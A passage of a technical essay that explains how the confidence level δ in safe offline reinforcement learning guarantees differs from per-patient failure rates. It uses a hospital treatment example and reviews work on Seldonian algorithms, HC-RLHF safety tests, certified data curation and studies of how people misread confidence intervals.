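The variance in the number of failures among N patients is the sum of two terms. The first comes from the random draw of episodes and grows in proportion to N. The second comes from the random draw of training data and grows roughly with N², so in a large deployment it dominates even if failure rates differ only modestly between the policies that different datasets would produce. Suppose p(D), the failure probability of the policy learned from dataset D, has an average of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.005. For 1,000 patients, the second term is then about 25 and the first only 9.9.

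Under Fast, the first catastrophe comes after 100 patients on average. It is no evidence that anything has gone wrong with the policy, which normally fails one patient in a hundred. A trial on 50 patients would show no catastrophe about 60% of the time. To conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the hospital would have to see 299 patients in a row without a failure. In the shared case, one patient is enough to show whether the policy fails. Real policies learned from bad logs seldom fail every patient, but one that fails 5% of them would still show at least one failure in a trial of 50 with probability 92%. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that separate runs of the same algorithm can end in different behaviour, which makes safety validation harder. A trial of one learned policy is therefore weak evidence about the policy that the next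 run produces.

If failures are shared, withdrawing the policy at the first failure cuts the expected number of failures from 10 to 0.01 and never interrupts a policy that works. If failures are independent, the same rule cuts the expected number from 10 to about 1, but only by ending almost every deployment early, usually within the first few hundred patients. Later patients then lose the higher-value treatment, even though their risk of failure under it is still 1%.

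All this assumes that the hospital learns each outcome before it treats the next patient. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) notes that most real agents run on many devices at once and are slow to patch, and that in crop management or clinical tests the outcome may take years to appear. If all 1,000 treatments begin before the first result is known, the stopping rule prevents no failures, and in the shared case there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 treatments fail.

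An insurer would expect ten claims from the hospital in either case. If failures are independent, a reserve for 20 claims is enough 99.85% of the time. In the shared case, that reserve is either unused or far too small. Insuring 100 hospitals helps if each has learned its own policy from its own data. On average, one of them has a faulty policy, so the insurer expects 1,000 claims in total. The standard deviation is still about 995, compared with 31 for independent failures. If all 100 hospitals bought the same learned policy, pooling would not help, and the insurer would face a 1% chance of 100,000 claims.

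A single risk measure like the one Rigter and colleagues use cannot capture this difference, because their method merges its models into one average model before applying the measure. If an episode has a single decision, a 1% belief that the policy always fails and a firm belief that it fails 1% of the time give the same average model, and so the same CVaR. That is reasonable for one patient, whose prospects are identical in the two cases, but the hospital and its insurer need to know p(D) and how it varies between datasets. Löhr and colleagues use separate parameters for the tail of outcomes and the range of plausible probabilities, although they leave open whether their method can provide a formal guarantee. A guarantee that limits p(D) needs one probability for the draw of the dataset and another for the draw of the episode.

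### Measuring each level in experiments

An experimenter has to train several policies and run each one many times to observe both kinds of chance. Chan and colleagues designed their reliability metrics to separate the two. Across training runs, they measure the interquartile range of performance (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) and the CVaR of final performance, which describes the worst runs. After training, they freeze each policy and compute the same two statistics across its repeated rollouts.

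Chan and colleagues tested five algorithms on simulated robots, with 30 training runs per task and 30 rollouts of each final policy. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance during training but ranked relatively poorly on both fixed-policy measures. On 60 Atari games, with five training runs per game, Rainbow had a significantly better median than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability metrics. They conclude that an algorithm that is reliable along one axis is not necessarily reliable along another. These agents learned online, so a training run is only analogous to a draw of the dataset, because it includes both the data the agent happened to gather and random choices inside the algorithm. Thirty rollouts are also too few to detect rare catastrophes reliably, since a policy that fails in 1% of its rollouts would show no failure in 30 of them about 74% of the time.

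Laroche and colleagues measured how much a trained policy's expected return depends on which dataset happens to be drawn. Their algorithm, SPIBB, improves on an existing baseline policy but copies the baseline's action probabilities wherever the dataset has too few records. On a grid of 25 cells, they generated a dataset, trained a policy on it and computed that policy's expected return, and they repeated this 100,000 times. They report the mean over all runs and the "1%-CVaR", which is the average over the worst 1% of runs. Each run's expected return is already a mean over episodes, so this CVaR describes the risk of drawing a bad dataset and leaves out the variation between episodes under a fixed policy.

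RaMDP, a competing method that penalises rarely recorded actions, had one of the best mean performances, but on small datasets its worst 1% of runs fell below the baseline. Learning without a safeguard produced very poor policies even from some large logs, because the baseline took certain actions so rarely that the log contained only one or two examples of them. One variant of SPIBB stayed above the baseline even in its worst 1% of runs.

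In the running example, nearly every log leads to Fast, so the 1%-CVaR across datasets is 0.99, which makes Fast look safe. But the 1%-CVaR across patients treated with Fast is 0. Both figures are correct, and a paper could report either one under the same name.

Reported results can also easily mix these levels. In their second test on small problems, Laroche and colleagues generated a new environment for every run, so the worst runs reflect hard environments as well as unlucky datasets. In a helicopter simulation, they could no longer compute expected returns exactly and had to estimate them. The baseline policy there is fixed and does not depend on the data, but its 10%-CVaR still differs from its mean, which they attribute to evaluation errors.

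Tanaka and Mahmood studied only training runs, 100 for each of 59 tasks. When PPO, a widely used algorithm, was trained to swing up a pendulum, 30% of its runs failed, but the range usually reported, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, did not include the failed runs. They suggest that such variation matters less in offline learning, where a bad training result does no harm by itself. That is true only if someone can recognise the bad policy before releasing it, and a hospital that cannot experiment on patients has little evidence besides the log used to train the policy.

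Many researchers do not look at variation between runs. *SoK* (2026), a review of 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, found that 38 discussed neither multiple training runs nor variance, and only 22 analysed variance over multiple runs.

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, are an exception in that field. They trained agents to defend simulated computer networks and reported both levels, using 25 training runs per setting and 1,000 episodes for each final policy. The score is the average number of compromised machines, so lower is better. In the more realistic of their two simulators, they compared the standard reward, which combines many penalties, with a simple reward for keeping the attacker out. The simple reward gave a better average score, 1.29 against 1.41, but a worse score in the worst 5% of evaluations, 3.11 against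 2.02. Its normalised spread across training runs was also wider, 0.46 against 0.31. In the other simulator, the simple reward gave better scores both on average and in the tail.

Their design measures variation between episodes much better than variation between training runs, because the worst 5% includes 50 of the 1,000 episodes but only about one of the 25 training runs. Laroche and colleagues had 1,000 runs in their worst 1% only because the grid was small enough to generate and solve 100,000 times. A hospital can count failures among the patients it treats, but it has only one log, so it cannot observe how p(D) would have varied had the records been different.

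## How the two probabilities get confused

A hospital treats many patients but has only one dataset, so its staff will naturally read the 0.95 probability in a guarantee as a share of patients. The field's notation and phrasing encourage this mistake, and experiments on how people read error bars suggest that professional training does little to prevent it.

### From an error rate to an amount of reward

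In the classification problems for which Valiant devised his model, ε is a failure rate for individual cases. Let S be the random training examples, h_S the rule that the learner derives from them, and c(x) the correct label of an example x. PAC learning requires

$$\Pr_{S}\Big[\ \Pr_{x}\big[h_S(x)\neq c(x)\big]\le\varepsilon\ \Big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

The corresponding requirement in offline reinforcement learning is

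$$\Pr_{D}\Big[\ V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_D)\le\varepsilon\ \Big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

| | Classification | Offline reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| δ limits | the chance of a misleading training sample | the chance of a misleading dataset |
| ε limits | the probability of a wrong label on a new example | the shortfall in average reward |
| If ε = 0.01 and the inner statement holds | at most 10 errors are expected in the next 1,000 cases | the number of failures in the next 1,000 cases has no stated limit |

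The classification formula contains one probability inside another, and the inner one is the chance of an error on the next case. The reinforcement learning formula replaces that inner probability with a difference between two averages, which leaves δ as the only probability. A reader who learned the (ε, δ) pair from classification and looks for the failure rate is therefore likely to mistake δ for it.

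The two formulas agree when an episode consists of a single labelling decision, with a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. A rule's value is then its accuracy. If some rule labels everything correctly, as the basic model assumes, the best value is 1, and any other rule's value gap equals its error rate.

Medicine rarely meets either condition. If a treatment either works or fails for each patient, and the best treatment fails for 10% of them, a gap of 0.01 allows a failure rate of 11%. If rewards can fall between 0 and 1, a policy with a larger gap can fail less often, as Steady does compared with Fast.

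Reinforcement learning kept the word "error" from classification. In *Unifying PAC and Regret*, Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) count the "ε-errors" of an agent that updates its policy between episodes. An ε-error is an episode in which the agent follows a policy whose value is more than ε below the best. With ε = 0.1, an episode in which a patient receives Steady and gets a return of 0.80 counts as an error, but one in which a patient receives Fast and suffers the catastrophe does not.

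### Ninety-five out of a hundred what?

"Safe with probability 95%" is a natural way to shorten a guarantee with δ = 0.05, but it omits what is safe and what the 95% is a share of. The guarantee applies to a policy, judged by its average, and the 95% is a share of the datasets that the hospital could have collected (the reference class, in statistical terms). In ordinary English, however, a treatment that is safe with probability 95% harms one patient in twenty.

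Dann and colleagues give a medical example that is easy to misread in this way. They write Δ_k for the value gap of the policy the agent follows in episode k. They criticize regret, the sum of these gaps, because it can be the same for a few bad mistakes and for many slight ones. They write that in drug treatment one would like to distinguish "infrequent severe complications (few large Δ_k)" from "frequent minor side effects (many small Δ_k)". They propose uniform-PAC, a criterion that limits the number of large gaps at every level of accuracy at once.

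The gap Δ_k is an average over everything that could happen to patient k. A complication that has probability q and lowers the reward by c adds qc to the gap. A 1% chance of losing a full unit therefore adds 0.01, and so does a side effect that is certain to occur and lowers the reward by 0.01. Δ_k is the same in both cases, although only the first involves a severe complication, which one patient in a hundred suffers.

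The illustration works if a "complication" means a bad choice of treatment. An agent that occasionally prescribes a drug that is almost certain to do serious harm has a few large gaps, and one that always prescribes a slightly inferior drug has many small ones. Dann and colleagues next raise the concern that an agent with optimal regret could still give the worst possible treatment to infinitely many patients. That concern is accurate and is also about the choice of treatment, so only the word "complications" suggests an event in a patient's body.

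Two other terms in the paper have the same double use. Dann and colleagues use "return" for the expected total reward of a policy, where many authors mean the total reward of a single episode. Their statement that "the return is within ε of the best" is therefore about an average, but a reader could take it to be about one patient. They also call δ a "failure tolerance" in their algorithm listing, where failure means that the algorithm's confidence intervals turn out wrong at some point in the run. Someone who enters 0.05 when configuring the software for a clinic could reasonably believe they had accepted a 5% failure rate among patients.

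A recent example is Steier's 2025 survey, which opens with the sentence "When data is scarce or mistakes are costly, average-case metrics fall short." According to the survey, practitioners instead need a guarantee with probability at least 1−δ that "the learned policy is ε-close to optimal after N episodes". Steier adds in the introduction that an autonomous vehicle's controller "must perform reliably from the outset, not merely on average over its lifetime".

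Steier contrasts two ways of judging a learner. Regret adds up the losses over the whole period of learning, so good later performance can make up for a bad start. A PAC guarantee applies to the finished policy, so it doesn't average over the learning period. It still averages over episodes, because Steier, like everyone else in the field, defines ε-close in terms of value. A vehicle controller can be exactly optimal from its first day and still crash on one trip in a thousand, if no other controller has a higher average return. The survey also argues that nobody should deploy a policy learned from hospital records without certifying, "with quantified confidence", that it improves on the status quo. This too is an improvement in the average, and the new policy can still cause more catastrophes than the old one, as in a move from Steady to Fast.

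### Precise averages and unpredictable patients

Psychologists have studied a closely related mistake outside machine learning. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) distinguishes inferential uncertainty (how precisely a study has measured an average) from outcome uncertainty (how much individual outcomes vary around it). A pessimistic learner's error bars correspond to the first, and the spread of returns under a fixed policy corresponds to the second.

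Their participants, recruited online, imagined playing a game in which the player who slides a boulder farther across the ice wins 250 "Ice Dollars" and the other player gets nothing. They could rent a special boulder for one contest. The standard boulder slid 100 metres on average and the special one 104, both with a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, so the special boulder would win about 57% of the time. Everyone saw a chart based on the same 1,000 slides of each boulder. For some, the error bars were 95% confidence intervals for the averages. For others, they were 95% prediction intervals, which cover most individual slides.

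With 1,000 slides, the 95% confidence interval extends less than a metre on either side of the average. Only about 5% of individual slides land inside it, so a reader who takes 95% as the chance that a single slide will land there overestimates that chance by a factor of nearly twenty.

Hofman and colleagues had 1,743 participants after excluding people who failed an attention check. Those who saw confidence intervals estimated their chance of winning with the special boulder at 86% on average, compared with 67% for those who saw prediction intervals. This is a large difference, equal to 1.29 standard deviations of the participants' answers. The confidence-interval group was also willing to pay 80 Ice Dollars to rent the boulder, compared with 50 in the other group. Both groups were willing to pay more than the rental was worth, which was 17.5 Ice Dollars for a player maximising expected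 winnings.

Some participants also read a caption that described both kinds of interval, regardless of which one their chart showed. The caption reduced the difference in what the two groups would pay but did not remove it; the amounts were now 72 and 54 Ice Dollars. The difference in their estimates of the chance of winning fell from 1.29 to 0.40 standard deviations. Participants still relied considerably on the chart even when the text gave them the correct information.

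In a second experiment, with 1,830 participants after exclusions, people also built a histogram of the slides they expected. They estimated the averages well with every type of chart, but not the spread. The true standard deviation was 15.3 metres. Histograms from people who saw confidence intervals had a standard deviation of about 11 metres, and those from people who saw prediction intervals or an animation of randomly drawn slides had one of about 17.5. A better boulder, with a true chance of winning of 76% instead of 57%, raised estimates of the chance of winning by ten percentage points among people who saw prediction intervals or the animation, but by only three among people who saw confidence intervals. Many in the confidence interval group already considered victory almost certain with the weaker boulder.

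These participants were laypeople, and Hofman and colleagues left open whether experts would do better. Zhang, Heck and colleagues (2023) tested this in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, using three preregistered, randomised experiments with medical professionals, professional data scientists and tenure-track faculty. Participants judged the size and importance of effects after seeing the same findings with only inferential uncertainty (the precision of the averages), only outcome variability, or both. The experts also overestimated treatment effects, in some cases by a lot, when the chart showed only inferential uncertainty. Showing both led to more accurate judgements and, on average, did not appear to change participants' other impressions of the results. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend plotting individual data points next to the estimates.

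Eckles (2023), in *confusions about inference prediction and probability of superiority*, accepts the main finding but criticises one of the measures. Probability of superiority is the chance that a random treated person does better than a random untreated one. Researchers often describe it as the chance that the treatment helps, which is a different quantity with a different reference class. This mistake can occur even in research on the confusion between inference and prediction. In an example that Eckles takes from Hand, a third of people would score 5 without treatment and 0 with it, a third would go from 1 to 2, and a third from 3 to 4. Treatment helps two people out of three, but a random treated person beats a random untreated one only a third of the time.

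The choice of display also matters for a hospital worried about rare catastrophes. A patient on Fast does better than a patient on Steady 99% of the time. For Fast, a prediction interval like those in the boulder experiments (the average plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations) would run from about 0.79 to 1.19. That range includes returns that cannot occur and leaves out zero, the return of every patient who suffers the catastrophe. A plot of the 1,000 individual patients would show about ten at zero.

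### Misreadings of the confidence level itself

A reader can also understand that δ refers to the data and still misread it. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals interpret such results. In a 2014 survey by Hoekstra and colleagues, nearly 600 Dutch psychology students and researchers read that a fictional professor had found a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for a mean. They then marked six statements as true or false, including one that the true mean lies between 0.1 and 0.4 with 95% probability.

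Hoekstra and colleagues considered all six statements false, because the 95% describes how often the procedure succeeds over repeated samples, not the one interval the professor obtained. Only about 2% of respondents rejected all six. According to *A Cross-Sectional Analysis of Students’ Intuitions When Interpreting CIs*, the average respondent accepted three, and experience with statistics made no apparent difference.

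The result is disputed. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, argue that the study's design may have produced it, and that accepting some of the statements does not prove a misunderstanding. They repeated the questionnaire with two correct statements added, and Lytsy and colleagues report that about 50% to 80% of first-year students still accepted each of the original false statements. Miller and Ulrich objected that respondents could have understood the statements in an unusual but correct sense. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, replied that nothing in the data suggests they did.

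All six statements are about a mean, so the survey is not evidence that people confuse means with individual outcomes. It is relevant to a different misreading of δ, which is that a hospital that has already learned its policy can be 95% sure that this particular policy is good. In the version of the running example where a catastrophe reduces reward by 20 units, Steady is the better treatment, and the algorithm picks it from about 54 logs in 100. A hospital whose algorithm has picked Fast has the worse policy, rather than a 54% chance of having the better one.

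Some other studies in the review are closer to the mistake of reading a result about averages as a result about individual patients. About a third of 707 pharmacists and pharmacy students believed that a statistically significant result guarantees clinical significance, meaning a benefit large enough to matter in patient care. But a very large trial can firmly establish a difference in averages that is too small for any patient to notice.

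### A defence of the usual wording

Theorists can reply that their statements are exact and their convention is openly stated. Dann and colleagues define a policy's quality as an expectation before stating any result, and they restate in their main theorem that it counts episodes in which "the expected return from the start state is not ε-optimal". A specialist will not mistake this for a claim about a single patient.

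The algorithms also set out to maximise the average, and a guarantee should be about the objective. For some decisions, only the average matters. If the boulder game had paid one Ice Dollar per metre, the special boulder would have been worth four dollars to a risk-neutral player, however much the slides varied, and the confidence interval would have been the right measure to use. The spread mattered because the prize was all or nothing. Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that a policy maker may care about the average over a large group, and Eckles doubts that choosing between treatments usually requires a measure of how predictable the outcomes are. A health service that wants the greatest total benefit from a fixed budget is much like a player paid by the metre.

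This is a good defence of the theorems but a weaker one of the sentences around them, because those are written for a wider audience. Dann and colleagues motivate their work with fields such as health care and education, "where non-expert users demand excellent outcomes". Such users will mostly read the abstract and introduction, and the caption in the boulder experiment suggests that a correct explanation elsewhere on the page would only partly help them. Nobody has run the experiment with guarantees for learned policies, so we don't know how many readers take δ for a failure rate among patients, but the remedy would take only a few extra sentences.

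### One theorem in plain words

For the two treatments, with 1,000 patients on each and δ = 0.05, the pessimistic learner's guarantee in its usual form is: "With probability at least 0.95, the learned policy is 0.094-optimal." A version for the hospital's management could read:

Imagine many hospitals that each record 1,000 patients on each treatment and use the same method to choose between the treatments. On average, at least 95 out of every 100 of these hospitals will choose a treatment whose average result, over all future patients, is at most 0.094 below that of the better treatment. The rest will give all their patients the worse treatment, and we cannot be certain from our records whether we are one of them. The 95% is a share of these hospitals and does not measure how many of our patients will suffer a catastrophe. Some may suffer one even if we have chosen the better treatment.

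## Safety tests that may refuse to release a policy

A pessimistic learner always returns a policy, even if the log supports only a very weak guarantee. A hospital with an acceptable treatment may prefer an algorithm that can also decline to recommend anything new. Algorithms of this kind usually follow four steps:

1. Split the log into a training part and a test part.
2. Use the training part to choose one candidate policy.
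3. Use the test part to compute a bound on the candidate's performance that is valid with probability at least 1−δ.
4. Release the candidate if the bound meets a fixed requirement. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", in which case the hospital keeps its present treatment.

Suppose the requirement is a value of at least v₀, and let L be the lower bound from step 3. The algorithm releases a candidate π_c only if L is at least v₀. If the candidate's true value is below v₀, L must therefore have come out above the true value, so

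$$\Pr_D\big[\pi_c \text{ released and } V(\pi_c)<v_0\big]\ \le\ \Pr_D\big[L>V(\pi_c)\big]\ \le\ \delta.$$

The second inequality holds because the algorithm chose the candidate without using the test part. δ bounds a probability over the random draw of the data. A refusal never counts as an error, so an algorithm that always refused would satisfy the guarantee for any δ.

### High-confidence policy improvement

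Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, put a fifth of the log in the training part and the rest in the test part. They explain that the test part must be used for only one candidate because an algorithm that tested two policies on the same data and released either one that passed could have an error rate as high as 2δ. The error rate would be much higher for a search through thousands of policies.

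The test records come from the behaviour policy, so the algorithm has to reweight them by importance sampling. A few episodes can get very large weights, which makes the average hard to bound. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh compared three ways to bound it. A concentration inequality needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, Student's t-test treats the average as normally distributed, and the bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by resampling the data.

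On simulated numbers with a similar heavy tail, the concentration bound was never wrong in 100,000 trials at a permitted error rate of 5%, while the bootstrap was wrong about 5% of the time. The concentration bound is more cautious, so it requires more data. On Mountain Car, a standard test problem, the algorithm could improve the policy with 900 episodes using the concentration bound and with as few as 50 using the bootstrap. The paper calls the t-test and bootstrap versions "semi-safe" because their error rates can exceed δ. They did not exceed it in the paper's experiments, where the measured error rate was below 0.6% on Mountain Car for every version and zero on the two other problems.

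In the running example, suppose the hospital currently uses Steady and sets v₀ = 0.80. The test part has 800 patients on Fast, with an average return of about 0.99. Hoeffding's inequality gives a one-sided error bar of 0.043 at δ = 0.05, so the lower bound is 0.947 and Fast passes. Fast would fail only if at least 126 of the 800 patients suffered the catastrophe. The test is working correctly, since Fast has a higher value than Steady, but it releases a treatment that causes a catastrophe in one patient in a hundred.

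### Seldonian algorithms

A user may care about something other than value, such as dangerously low blood sugar. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, let the user choose a function g that is positive for unacceptable policies. An algorithm a, which turns a dataset into a policy, must then satisfy

$$\Pr_D\big[g(a(D))\le 0\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

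They call such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. "No Solution Found" counts as acceptable by definition.

The paper states that D is the only source of randomness in the formula, so δ is not the chance that a patient comes to harm. Its supplement calls this a common point of confusion. A reader could misread δ because the paper also describes it as a limit on "the admissible probability of undesirable behavior".

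The supplement also discusses chance-constrained optimisation, an older method with a very similar formula:

$$\Pr_W\big[g(\theta,W)\le 0\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

Here θ is a fixed solution, such as a robot's controller, and W is the environment it will meet. This δ limits the chance that the controller causes harm in use, so it is much closer in meaning to α. The two formulas differ only in which quantity is random.

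For reinforcement learning, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues assign each episode a harm score and require that the new policy's average score be no higher than the current policy's. They tested this on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, where a policy determines how much insulin to inject before a meal and an episode is one day. The harm score measured low blood sugar, with especially large penalties for dangerous levels. A standard algorithm that accounted for low blood sugar only in its reward often returned policies that made it more common. Their Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve the initial policy with one to five months of data. Because the test compares averages over days, a patient can still have a dangerous day under a policy that passes.

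### Average harm in language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the same design to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to write responses that people prefer. The policy π is the language model, and an episode is one response y to one prompt x. Their method, HC-RLHF, learns two scores from people's comparisons of responses, a reward for helpfulness and a cost C(x, y) for harmfulness. The constraint is

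$$g(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[C(x,y)\big]-\tau\ \le\ 0,$$

where τ is the highest average cost that the user accepts.

The test data consist of prompts, so the candidate model can respond to them directly and the algorithm does not have to reweight anything. With m prompts, let ḡ be the average of C − τ over the responses and s its standard deviation. The algorithm releases the model if

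$$U=\bar g+\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\ \le\ 0,$$

where the last factor is a quantile of Student's t distribution, about 1.65 for δ = 0.05 and large m. During training, HC-RLHF uses a stricter version of this constraint with wider error bars, so that the candidate is likely to pass.

The theorem assumes that ḡ is normally distributed. This is a good approximation for large m unless very rare responses have very high costs. As an extreme example, suppose one response in 10,000 has a cost of 20,000 and all others have a cost of −1. The average cost is about 1, so the model is unsafe at τ = 0. But a test on 4,000 prompts has a 67% chance of including no costly responses, in which case the model passes. Chittepu and colleagues note that Hoeffding's inequality could replace the t-test if the costs have known limits. They also warn that the guarantee can weaken if users' prompts change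 after training.

The HC-RLHF experiments used three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, and compared the results with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that constrains average cost but has no safety test. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged the HC-RLHF version of the Llama model more helpful in 55% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%, and more harmless in 46% and less harmless in 29%. The rest were ties.

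One experiment checked the guarantee by running HC-RLHF 30 times on the smallest model with δ = 0.1 and τ = 0, each time with a resampled dataset of 1,000 prompts. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, and none was unsafe on a large held-out set. If the trials were independent, 30 successes would be just enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%. However, the experiment provides little evidence about the test itself, because there was no unsafe candidate to reject. In a further experiment with the Llama model, with one trial per limit, both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7 on average cost, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12.

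"Unsafe" here means the average modelled cost is above τ. Suppose 80% of a model's responses have a cost of −5 and 20% have a cost of 10, where a positive cost means the response is harmful. The average is −2, so the model counts as safe at τ = 0. It passes a test on 4,000 prompts almost every time, even though one response in five is harmful. So δ = 0.05 does not mean 95% of responses are safe. A model can also count as unsafe when 99% of its responses are harmless, for example if those have a cost of −0.1 and the other 1% have a cost of 20.

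In the comparison with Safe RLHF, the cost model classified between 97% and 99% of the HC-RLHF responses as safe. Chittepu and colleagues had to measure this share because it cannot be calculated from δ and τ.

Another problem is that HC-RLHF's training loss doesn't fix the zero point of the cost scale. The method learns C from pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the loss depends only on the difference between their costs. Adding 5 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well, but a model that met the threshold τ = 0 could then fail it. Safe RLHF gives zero some meaning by including extra training terms that raise the costs of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones, but HC-RLHF omits these terms.

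### From average harm to the chance of harm

The same test can limit the probability that an episode fails. The user only has to replace the cost with an indicator that is 1 if the episode fails and 0 otherwise. The average of this indicator is the failure probability, so the constraint becomes

$$g(\pi)=\Pr_{\tau\sim\pi}[\text{failure}]-\alpha\ \le\ 0,$$

where τ again stands for an episode. The guarantee is then

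$$\Pr_D\big[\pi_D \text{ released and } p(D)>\alpha\big]\ \le\ \delta.$$

This guarantee has two levels. α limits the share of future patients who suffer a failure, and δ limits the chance that the hospital, relying on its log, releases a policy whose failure rate exceeds α. In an example from Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, the user of a tumour classifier could require that it mistake a malignant tumour for a benign one with probability at most 0.1%. δ would then limit the chance that the training data produce a classifier that makes this mistake more often.

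Because each outcome is 0 or 1, the hospital can use an exact binomial test. Suppose it sets α = 0.005 and δ = 0.05 and again has 800 test patients on Fast. If Fast's failure rate were exactly 0.5%, the chance of seeing no catastrophes would be 1.8%, and the chance of seeing at most one would be 9.1%. Only the first is below δ, so the hospital can release Fast only if there are no catastrophes. Fast's true rate is 1%, so it passes with probability 0.03%, whereas it passed the test of average value almost every time.

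A strict limit also makes the test refuse good treatments. It would refuse a treatment that fails only one patient in a thousand 55% of the time, even though that failure rate is well within the limit. With α = 0.02, the test allows up to nine catastrophes, and Fast passes about 72% of the time.

The binomial test works here because the log contains patients who received Fast. For a policy with several decisions per episode, the hospital would have to reweight the recorded failures, and the weights would be heavy-tailed, as in the 2015 method.

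### Training again after a refusal

After a refusal, a hospital will probably collect more data, train a new candidate and test again. Each run is another chance to release a bad policy. With 20 independent runs at δ = 0.05, the chance of releasing at least one can be as high as

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64.$$

The chance is this high only if every candidate is unsafe and passes 5% of the time. If all the candidates are safe, the chance is zero. If the runs share data, their errors may not be independent, and the only general upper bound on the chance is the sum of the δ values, which here is 1.

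Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh propose an algorithm called Daedalus that repeats the test as new episodes arrive, and they state that its guarantee applies to each iteration separately. For practical use they recommend a variant that reuses test data from earlier iterations. Its tests are not strictly valid, because the earlier data influenced which policies the algorithm ran and therefore which candidates it later proposes. They accept this because the variant can test each candidate on more data, and because they expect the concentration bound to be conservative enough to outweigh the error.

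Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, built a loop that trains and tests a policy until it passes. In their Mountain Car experiments, each round used 300 new episodes, 20 for training and 280 for testing, with δ = 0.05 and at most ten rounds. They collect new data each round to avoid the problem of multiple comparisons, which keeps earlier tests from biasing later ones, but the chance of an error still accumulates. If the policy were worse than the behaviour policy in all ten rounds, the loop could release it with probability up to 40%, even if every bound had exactly the stated error rate. The risk depends on how quickly the policy improves. If it were worse only in the first three rounds, that probability would be at most 14%.

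A hospital can prevent this by dividing δ among the runs in advance. If δ is 0.05 and there are 20 runs, each run gets 0.0025, and Hoeffding's error bar becomes 41% wider. If the hospital doesn't know how many runs there will be, run k can use δ/(k(k+1)), since these amounts never add up to more than δ.

### What δ means after a pass

The guarantee limits the chance that a run releases an unsafe policy, but a hospital whose candidate has just passed wants to know the chance that this policy is unsafe, which can be much higher. Suppose that in 1,000 runs with δ = 0.05, 900 candidates are unsafe and 100 are safe. If 5% of the unsafe candidates and half of the safe ones pass, the test releases 45 unsafe policies and 50 safe ones, so 47% of the released policies are unsafe. Yet the chance of releasing an unsafe policy is at most δ in every run, and only 4.5% of all runs release one.

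The result depends heavily on how many candidates were unsafe to begin with:

| Unsafe candidates in 1,000 runs | Unsafe policies released | Safe policies released | Unsafe share of released policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 450 | 1.1% |
| 500 | 25 | 250 | 9.1% |
| 900 | 45 | 50 | 47% |
| 990 | 49.5 | 5 | 91% |

A pass is still useful evidence. Safe candidates are ten times as likely to pass as unsafe ones, so a pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is safe by ten. But the hospital needs to know the odds before the test, and those depend on how good its training method is. Without that knowledge, it can use the general limit

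$$\Pr[\text{unsafe}\mid\text{released}]\ \le\ \frac{\delta}{\Pr[\text{released}]}.$$

For δ = 0.05, the limit is 10% if half of all runs end in a release and 100% if only one run in twenty does. At 100%, the guarantee by itself provides no information about the released policies.

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, state this limitation for their own certificate and measure its effect. Their method removes unsafe episodes from a log before training. It learns a safety score from comparisons of short clips and ranks whole episodes by that score. A labeller then marks whether each of 200 randomly chosen episodes exceeded its safety budget. A statistical test uses these labels to choose a cut-off score, and a policy learns to imitate the episodes above it. If no cut-off passes, the method reports that it has no certificate and uses a cautious selection instead.

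The certificate applies to the training set. With δ = 0.1, there is at most a 10% chance that the method issues a certificate and that more than a chosen share of the selected episodes, usually 25%, are unsafe. The log is treated as fixed, so the only randomness is in which 200 episodes are chosen for labeling. Haroon and Fleming repeated that choice 2,000 times for each of several simulated robot tasks, using three trained versions of the score.

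| Task | Draws with a certificate | Draws with a false certificate | False share of certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 4.3% | 7% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 4.7% | 20% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 4.7% | 100% |

The guarantee limits the third column, which is below 10% and nearly the same for all three tasks. The last column matters to someone who holds a certificate. On PointGoal2, every certificate is false because even the best cut-off leaves too many unsafe episodes.

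Haroon and Fleming therefore suggest also reporting, with each certificate, an estimate of how often the method would issue one and the resulting limit on the share of certificates that are false. This limit held in all 24 of their test cases where at least a tenth of the draws produced a certificate. It held in only one of the other 16, because the estimate is too high when certificates are rare.

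A valid certificate for the training set does not make the policy safe either. On the Swimmer task, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, but the policy that imitated them had an average cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20. Average cost was within budget on 12 of 15 tasks. For single episodes pooled over all 15 tasks, Haroon and Fleming put the probability of exceeding the budget at 0.224, compared with 0.627 for policies that imitated the entire log.

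### A probability for the dataset in hand

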